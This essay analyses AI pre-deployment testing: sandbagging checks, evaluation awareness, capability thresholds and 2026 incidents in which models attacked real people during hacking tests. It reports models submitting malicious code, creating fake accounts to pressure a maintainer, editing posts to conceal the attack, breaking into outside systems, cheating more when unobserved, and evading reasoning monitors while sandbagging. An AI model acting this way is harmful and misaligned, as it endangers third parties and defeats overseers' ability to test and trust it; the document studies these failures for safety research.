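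METR also looked for signs of sandbagging in GPT-5's written reasoning. An AI monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of it, although people who read some of the reasoning saw that GPT-5 sometimes recognised it was being tested. A written plan to fail would have been strong evidence of sandbagging, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that the model was trying its best, because the monitor might have missed a plan or the model might not have written one down.

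METR later reported that a different monitor, based on GPT-5, caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If its misses were independent, it would have only a 0.04% chance of missing five cases in a row. The bigger worry is that a model might never write down its reasons for underperforming, in which case reading more runs wouldn't help.

METR sent OpenAI a checklist about things it couldn't observe, including how GPT-5 had been trained and what the company's own tests showed. OpenAI answered in writing that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and that no training had directly pushed GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. These answers increased METR's confidence that its results weren't misleading,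 according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

Outsiders can learn from an assurance what a company knows, if the company is honest, but not what it has failed to notice. For example, a model might learn to hide its reasoning as a side effect of other training, and OpenAI's statement about *direct* pressure would still be true. METR said it had not verified similar assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and was assuming they were true. The review of the model's reasoning also depends partly on such assurances, because a model trained to hide its reasoning could pass the review.

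METR acknowledged that its GPT-5 tests had no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the tests. It relied on its judgement that faking the results without being caught was probably well beyond current models. That argument was reasonable for GPT-5 but gets weaker as models improve. METR expected to need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including stronger fine-tuning.

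In June 2026, METR again used access to a model's reasoning and an updated set of answers, this time for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating had made its time horizon uncertain. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's fairly obvious misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice something worse. It also warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

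## Do models behave the same in a test as in use?

METR's staff read GPT-5's reasoning and saw that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. This matters most for propensity evaluations, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. People often confuse three questions about it: whether a model can tell a test from real use when asked, whether it considers this without being asked, and whether it then acts differently. A model could be excellent at recognizing tests and still behave the same way in them as in real use.

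### Can models spot a test?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones. The study covered 13 benchmarks, and the real sessions came from public collections of chats and coding work. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would affect anyone. Its score for the transcript was the share of its answers that suggested the session was a test.

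The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real session. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The judges' AUROCs were between 0.76 and 0.89.

Some of that comes from the choice of transcripts. About 76% of the tests were chats, against 56% of the real sessions, so a judge could score about 0.60 just by calling every chat a test. The judges did much better, but a company's real traffic would differ from these public collections, and the scores might differ too.

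Judges' scores for a real session also depended on the style of the model that produced it. Every judge, whichever company made it, rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Such differences between the models that produced the sessions accounted for 11% of the variation in these scores, enough to change which judge comes out best.

EvalDetectBench doesn't measure whether models consider that they might be in a test without being asked, or whether they change their behavior if they do. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on how well models recognize tests unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes the models answered honestly when asked, which nobody has tested.

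### Newer models notice more

In each of the three closed model families in the study, the newest model was the best at spotting tests. The cleanest comparison is between two of Google's Pro models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.76, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.87. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but the lowest was for Haiku, its small model, so the rise could partly reflect size rather than generation. Earlier research that Li and colleagues cite found that internal signs of test awareness in openly available models grow predictably with size.

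There is also evidence that models mention being tested without being asked. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of its runs on some tests for scheming. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These counts miss any awareness that doesn't appear in a model's written output.

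Anthropic now also looks for awareness in its models' internal activity. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the share of audit transcripts in which a model seemed to treat the situation as a test internally and let that shape a real choice: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The 43% could include cases where the model noticed a test and wrote tidier code, which is no great worry, as well as cases where it noticed and decided not to lie, which is more worrying.

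The direct way to find out is to tell a model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a task that invites cheating. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. It cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

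This work took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line could also have worked as a reminder to behave, regardless of what the model believed before. Still, the large difference between the two models is a reason to be careful with low cheating rates for Fable 5.2, such as the average of about 10% that peralice and colleagues found on their unfinished benchmark.

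### The July 2026 incident

A model in a hacking test attacked real people. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models were asked to break into a simulated network. In ten of the 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

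AISI had left internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off to test the models' full capabilities. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules, but the model also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 for Mythos 5. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used public messages and accounts that one agent had left behind, so the count does not establish a rate of about one in five.

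Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reran the episode from just before the model submitted the malicious code, with another program simulating the internet. They edited the summary the model was working from to include up to 16 details suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

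With about four added details, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run with all 16 details. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. Asking a model about a situation is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does in it.

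### Better behaved, or better at spotting the test?

The replays began in the middle of one unusual attack, so the same researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios. In each, they gave a model a hacking exercise and measured whether it would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short | Wrote that its tool results were fake |
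|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | under 10% |
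| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | under 10% |

Anthropic's later models misbehaved less than Mythos 5, but they also considered much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models are better behaved or better at recognising this kind of test.

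By a rough calculation, Opus 5 would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs for the second explanation to account fully for its 1% attack rate. This assumes that it never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 does. That is a lot of runs, so I would guess that at least part of the improvement is real. But written reasoning can't settle the question, because a model may suspect a test without writing that it does.

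The two zeros in the table also mean different things. GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone further. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reasons, but it may have known what the test was for.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have attacked more readily than it would have on the real internet, because it usually wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. The attacks were outside the task even in the simulation, and models sometimes claim to be in a simulation when they are not.

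### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during the company's own hacking exercises. As Anthropic explained in July, the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a package containing harmful code on PyPI, a public site where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all of them probably run by security companies that check new packages. One of the systems leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into a company's live database.

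The other models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was seeing a replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it kept attacking. The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

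Anthropic first said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were simulated. In September it said it should not have based such a strong claim on the models' reasoning alone. When researchers showed Mythos 5 each tool result from its incident separately, it judged 79% to be likely signs of a real system, though during the incident it had clearly labelled the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions.

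Anthropic also edited the transcript and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. When the edits added signs of a real system, such as realistic security certificates, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It continued to act outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without these signs.

The model seems to know it may do harm and to carry on anyway, which is roughly how Anthropic interprets the result. The evidence for that interpretation is weaker than it appears from the 88% figure. In a related experiment, which combined reruns from this point and an earlier one, researchers asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might 17% of the time after seeing the realistic signs and 10% of the time without them, and the margins of error overlapped.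 The signs may have changed what the model mentioned more than what it concluded. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

The timing of a reminder mattered as well as the model's beliefs. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. A short test, in which the model has only recently read the rules, could therefore make it look much more obedient than it is ten hours into a job.

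Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise for its newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In AISI's scenarios, those two newer models had tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The studies used different tasks and counted different actions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the models' guesses about their surroundings may also help explain the gap. In Anthropic's version, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A model may act better than it would in real use if it suspects its behaviour is being tested, or worse if it thinks nothing around it is real.

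### Making tests more like real use

The obvious remedy is to build tests that models can't recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tested could not reliably tell its scenarios from real deployment data, even when asked to. Such tests can therefore be built, at least for the models of early 2026. But GPT-6 Astra's reaction to the later hacking scenarios shows how quickly a more capable model can recognise a simulation.

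Small details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw inside one of its sealed test systems and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a person operating the system and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Realism also conflicts with containment. AISI gave the models it tested internet access because real attackers have it, and the models used that access to reach real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring during tests and tighter limits on internet access. These measures are worth having, but a model that finds most of the internet blocked has another clue that it is in a test.

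Hacking tests have a further difficulty. Genuine hacking exercises are also simulations, so more realism can't resolve the ambiguity. But testers can include exercises with mixed signals about what is real, and check that the model stops when it can't tell. Anthropic learned from its incidents that it had never run a hacking exercise with both mixed signals and no permitted solution.

Another approach is to replay real usage. OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the new model write its own. The request is real, but the earlier replies still carry the old model's style. When Li and colleagues replaced as many as nine of the last messages, differences between the original models still affected the judges' scores, though this doesn't show that a model would recognise the replay as a test. I think a larger limitation is that old conversations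 reflect what people asked of old models, so they include few of the two-day jobs that people will give the next one. For those jobs, a tester would have to simulate the tool results again.

Several teams, including Anthropic, have also looked inside models and found patterns of internal activity linked to evaluation awareness. They have shown that strengthening or suppressing these patterns changes safety-relevant behaviour. Suppressing them is the best available way to estimate what a model would do if it did not suspect a test, but it may change more than the suspicion, and outside testers of closed models usually lack the access it requires. Interpreting internal activity is also uncertain. One tool Anthropic used on Mythos 5 describes the activity in ordinary language, but its descriptions sometimes include invented details, and the evidence that the model's statements differed from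 its internal state was weak.

Monitoring a model after release avoids the problem of artificial tests, because the use is real. OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power. But people are already using the model by then, so monitoring has to be fast enough to block an action before it does damage.

Monitors can also fail. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, new ones that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that reviewed the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to wrongly classify the environment as simulated. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that visible reasoning has become a less complete source of evidence about what models are doing. Reviewers also have to know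 which transcripts to examine. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident, which came to light only in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR.

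## What can pre-deployment testing still rule out?

For years, developers could argue that a model was safe to release because it wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. This argument avoids much of the trouble with behavioural tests. A model that can't design a weapon also can't do it when nobody is watching, so it matters less whether the model recognises the test.

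Developers turn the argument into a procedure by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists thresholds first among the features that twelve companies' policies share.

### From a named danger to a decision

In biology, for example, OpenAI defines a model as having "High" capability if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Nobody can test that directly, so OpenAI uses proxies, such as questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI set in advance.

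If the model stays below those scores, an internal group of OpenAI leaders may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action. If it scores higher, the group can call for safeguards straight away or ask for a "deep dive", which might include expert testers or laboratory studies. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical", OpenAI's level for unprecedented dangers, needs them during development.

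Models improve between assessments, so a developer also needs a margin. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model should trigger "alert thresholds" before it reaches the dangerous level. The faster models improve, the less warning this margin gives. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months at 80% reliability, and newer models then improved faster than that too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An alert set two doublings below the dangerous level would have given 16 months' warning at the first rate and about 9 at the second.

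Google DeepMind says it may test more often if its safety margin becomes too small. It may also raise an alert threshold that a model has just crossed, if it judges that the model is still far from being dangerous. Raising the threshold is sensible when the test was too easy, but it means the same company decides both that the alarm was false and where to set the new threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

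Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed tests. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is probably an honest description of the science, but it leaves outsiders unable to name in advance a test result that should stop a release.

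### Why passing a proxy test proves little

Anyone who can design a new pathogen can answer textbook questions about viruses. So a model that fails those questions, even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, can't design one. Passing doesn't show that a model can, because it may have only textbook knowledge.

Suppose testers see a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and they expect a model with that ability to pass the proxy test 95% of the time. What they learn from the test depends on how often models without the ability also pass.

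| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 35% |
| 90% | 5% | 10.5% |

Most of the weak models in the first row fail, and a fail nearly settles the question. In the second row, nine in ten models pass, and a pass raises the testers' estimate only from 10% to about 10.5%.

Making a test harder helps only until it is harder than the dangerous task itself. Beyond that point, a dangerous model can fail the test, so failure no longer rules out the danger. The most useful test for ruling out a danger is slightly easier than the dangerous task, but as models approach the threshold, fewer and fewer tests are both easier than that task and still too hard for the models to pass.

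### From "not capable enough" to "cannot rule out"

In April 2025, OpenAI still wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, though it had not shown that the model had done so. In June 2025, OpenAI described similar preparations as its models approached the High threshold in biology.

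AI research was the next area where automated tests could no longer rule out a capability. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and automated tests had shown that earlier models fell short of it. Claude Opus 4.6 maxed out those tests in early 2026, so Anthropic resorted to asking its staff whether the model met the threshold.

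OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

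OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company got from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model can do, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the answers in training. So it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

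Experts then tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them to break out of the browser's protections and take full control of the operating system. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model.

By the end of this process the proxies hardly mattered, because the model had done something very close to the dangerous thing itself. There was still a step of judgement, from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems, but it was a cautious one. An outside test could have pointed the other way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in a test on real software and hardware, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. A company that had chosen an Elite solution as its threshold would have concluded that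 Astra was below it. (The model's better score on hard challenges than on medium ones also suggests that the labels are rough.)

The difference between "cannot rule out" and "meets the threshold" matters because the 2025 framework tells OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It designated the model Critical only after it had spent weeks strengthening its protections, by which time it considered them sufficient for release. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model was designated Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

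### What developers use instead

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate that entry-level job, and they said no. Their opinion is useful because they know the job and use the model, and it covers untidy parts of research that no benchmark includes. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and they have much the same experience, so their 16 answers aren't independent. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

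Anthropic's current policy replaces the entry-level threshold for AI research with a far higher one. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace *all* of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, they would have to gain the equivalent of an 81-fold increase in one year.

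Nobody can run that second test on a model before release, because it depends on the company's record over months. Google DeepMind also allows itself to use evidence of how much AI speeds up its own research. It argues that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into this use of AI than it does, so the speedup it sees should be near the upper limit. A record of real progress can't saturate like a benchmark, but it comes late and only the company can see most of it.

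Trials with human users measure the danger more directly. Researchers give one group the model and another group ordinary tools, then compare how well they do on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. But these trials can be slow. One by AIxBio on biological weapons development took months, which is about as long as a frontier model remains among the most capable. It is also hard to rule anything out with a small trial. Suppose 4 of 20 people succeed without the model and 8 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −8 to +48 points, so the model might make no difference or might more than triple people's chances of success.

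Expert testers can look for dangers that no benchmark covers, as they did with Astra. Finding one is convincing evidence, but when they find none, the reader has to trust that they had enough skill and time. Hardly anyone is qualified to test for the most serious biological dangers. Anthropic defines its upper biological threshold as the ability to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people, and those specialists are best placed to judge whether a model has reached it.

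The last option is to apply the safeguards without settling what the model can do. This is the most defensible option, because a mistaken precaution does much less harm than a mistaken release. Still, OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

Developers who rely on safeguards as a precaution also have to show that the safeguards work, which takes testing too. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick models into helping with harmful hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Stopping the other 8.5% depended on other layers of protection. Attackers also adapt, which is why Anthropic says it can't guarantee that its protections will always hold.

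### How the hacking networks ran out

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his firm's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. By late 2025 the company had decided those benchmarks were "useless". Slater sells security testing, so he has an interest in saying this, but he gives a specific reason. Older benchmarks consist of isolated puzzles, while a real attacker has to move through a whole network without being stopped.

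AISI built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test models. Experts link computers, services and security flaws into a chain, and the model has to work its way from an initial foothold to the end. AISI acknowledged that, unlike a well-protected company's network, its ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these networks, a small and weakly defended one. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second to do so.

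AISI tested models on networks without defenders. A model that can't get through an undefended network almost certainly can't get through the same network with defenders, so the easier conditions made a failure more reassuring and good evidence for ruling out the danger. Once models began to succeed, the lack of defenders became the main reason to doubt what the results meant, because defenders might have caught the models.

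No model had compromised AISI's hardest network before December. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that both of these OpenAI models had done so, unaided, in every completed run. The network was hardened and AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks had a median cost of $168, so an attacker who failed could easily afford to try again.

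OpenAI's safeguards were off and there were no active defenders. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The models may have needed that extra access to succeed, or it may only have saved them time, so these runs don't show how often they would have succeeded without it. "Every completed run" also excludes any runs that stopped early.

Even so, AISI considers the result support for OpenAI's Critical rating, and that seems right, because the models found their own way through a hardened system. The network is no longer much use for ruling out danger in models this strong, though a corrected version, or one with human defenders, might restore some of its value. Only about eight months passed between models' first success on a weak network and their success on the hardest one.

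### Was Mythos overhyped?

Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Some people suspected the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that the model really was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear whether it was much better at finding them in practice.

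Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Finding one means noticing that a program handles some input wrongly. Exploiting it means using that mistake to gain control of the computer, which can take far more work. A large improvement in exploitation alone is dangerous because many known flaws haven't been fixed. So Epoch AI's review mostly supports Anthropic's caution, but not the broader claim that the model transformed the search for flaws.

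A result seven months ahead of trend is also a problem for anyone who relies on a safety margin. A developer who had set an alert at the capability level the trend predicted seven months before the dangerous level would have had no warning.

### Short windows and changing models

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its "cannot rule out" statement. It published the Critical designation on September 1 and released the model on September 3, so outsiders had two days to respond before the public could use it. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to expand on the limits of its alignment tests. The revision adds that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", a caveat that would have been more useful at release, when people were deciding how far to trust the model.

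A test result also applies only to the version tested. Developers keep training a model after release, and they can't repeat every test for every update. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment if a new version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the original case for safety. It compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, which is a good rule because otherwise small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering a test. But it judges the size of the change partly from general benchmarks, and a saturated benchmark can hide a large improvement.

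Anthropic publishes a full report on its models' risks every three to six months instead of with each release. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed.

A low score can also mislead if the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that, when researchers told the model to underperform on tests without getting caught, it could do so without being detected by the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI found this only under instruction, which is very different from a model choosing to do it. But a developer who wants to rule out a danger because a model scored badly now has to explain why it believes the model wasn't holding back.

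### Danger before release

Pre-deployment testing can itself cause harm. In mid-2026, during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards it used in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

That suggests a gap, because developers have often held internal models to looser rules than public ones. Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, though it also covers high-risk internal uses of models that could speed up AI research or act against their instructions. Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so its staff may have been using the model for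 weeks before the analysis appears.

OpenAI tightened its rules after the break-in. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. It also announced monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A new model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier reinforcement learning run.

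Testing earlier closes part of the gap, but the tests still have to detect the problem. OpenAI based one of its new evaluations on the Hugging Face incident, giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checking whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Less than four weeks later, AISI reported that, in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on outside software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

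Both results can be true, because Astra usually believed, correctly, that AISI's scenarios were fake, and because the two tests tempted it in different ways. OpenAI's test is reasonable evidence that Astra is less likely to repeat what happened at Hugging Face. But that test couldn't rule out a different kind of attack, and a company that used only its own test would have had no reason to look for one.

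By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

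"Many" doesn't tell us how many employees have doubts, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But these employees have seen test results that outsiders haven't, and their doubts conflict with their employers' commercial interest, unlike the answers of the 16 researchers who said Opus 4.6 could not do an entry-level job. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports that last point, since the model responsible had never been released.

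## When is it reasonable to discount a failure because models improve?

People often respond to a bad test result by saying that AI is improving too fast for the result to matter. They may mean that a newer model has already made the tested one out of date, or that a future model will fix the problem. Anyone with access to the newer model can run the test on it to see whether it still fails. Nobody can test a future model yet, so the promised fix is a forecast, and people have to live with the failure in the meantime.

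### "That model is out of date"

An Oxford University study found that AI often gave people wrong health advice. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, pointed out that its participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. OpenAI had since upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, the physician Vinay Prasad called a June 2026 comparison of medical AI tools "already obsolete" because its latest tests dated from February.

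Prasad has a point about rankings, because developers keep updating their products and the most accurate one in February may not be the most accurate in June. The Oxford finding is harder to dismiss. Axios reports that the wrong advice came mostly from how users asked their questions, and a newer model that knows more medicine will still get the same vague questions. It might be better at asking for the missing details, which would reduce the problem, but the release of GPT-5.2 doesn't show that. Someone would have to repeat the study with new participants to find out.

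### How far behind is the research?

Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers to examine the complaint, made by critics like Roose, that researchers test outdated models. For 12,668 of the papers, they could compare the most capable model tested with the best model available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it widened by about 4 points a year. Successive generations of the same model line differ by about 12 points on average, so the best model in the typical paper was nearly a generation behind.

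Vague reporting explains some of this gap. Of 8,775 papers from 2025, 810 apparently tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 174 of those named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others named only "ChatGPT", which the audit treated as a model from June 2023. Someone using ChatGPT in 2025 probably had a much better one. When the audit assigned a model by date instead, the median gap fell only to 9.01 points, so vague reporting isn't the main explanation.

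The test dates matter much more. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure.

The 180-day assumption could produce much of that difference. Suppose a team tests the best model available in January and publishes a year later. The true gap is zero, but the assumption dates the test to July, when a better model may already have come out. Assuming 365 days instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, close to the figure for the dated papers. That doesn't prove that most papers take a year, because a longer assumed delay also moves many tests back to the day the model came out, when its gap was smallest.

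The dated papers may also be unrepresentative, because a team careful enough to record the date may also take more care to choose a recent model. About 28% of the medical papers gave a date, compared with 5% of the coding papers. Applying the 180-day rule to the dated papers as well would show how much of the difference comes from the rule. Until that is done, 10.45 is a rough estimate that could be far too high.

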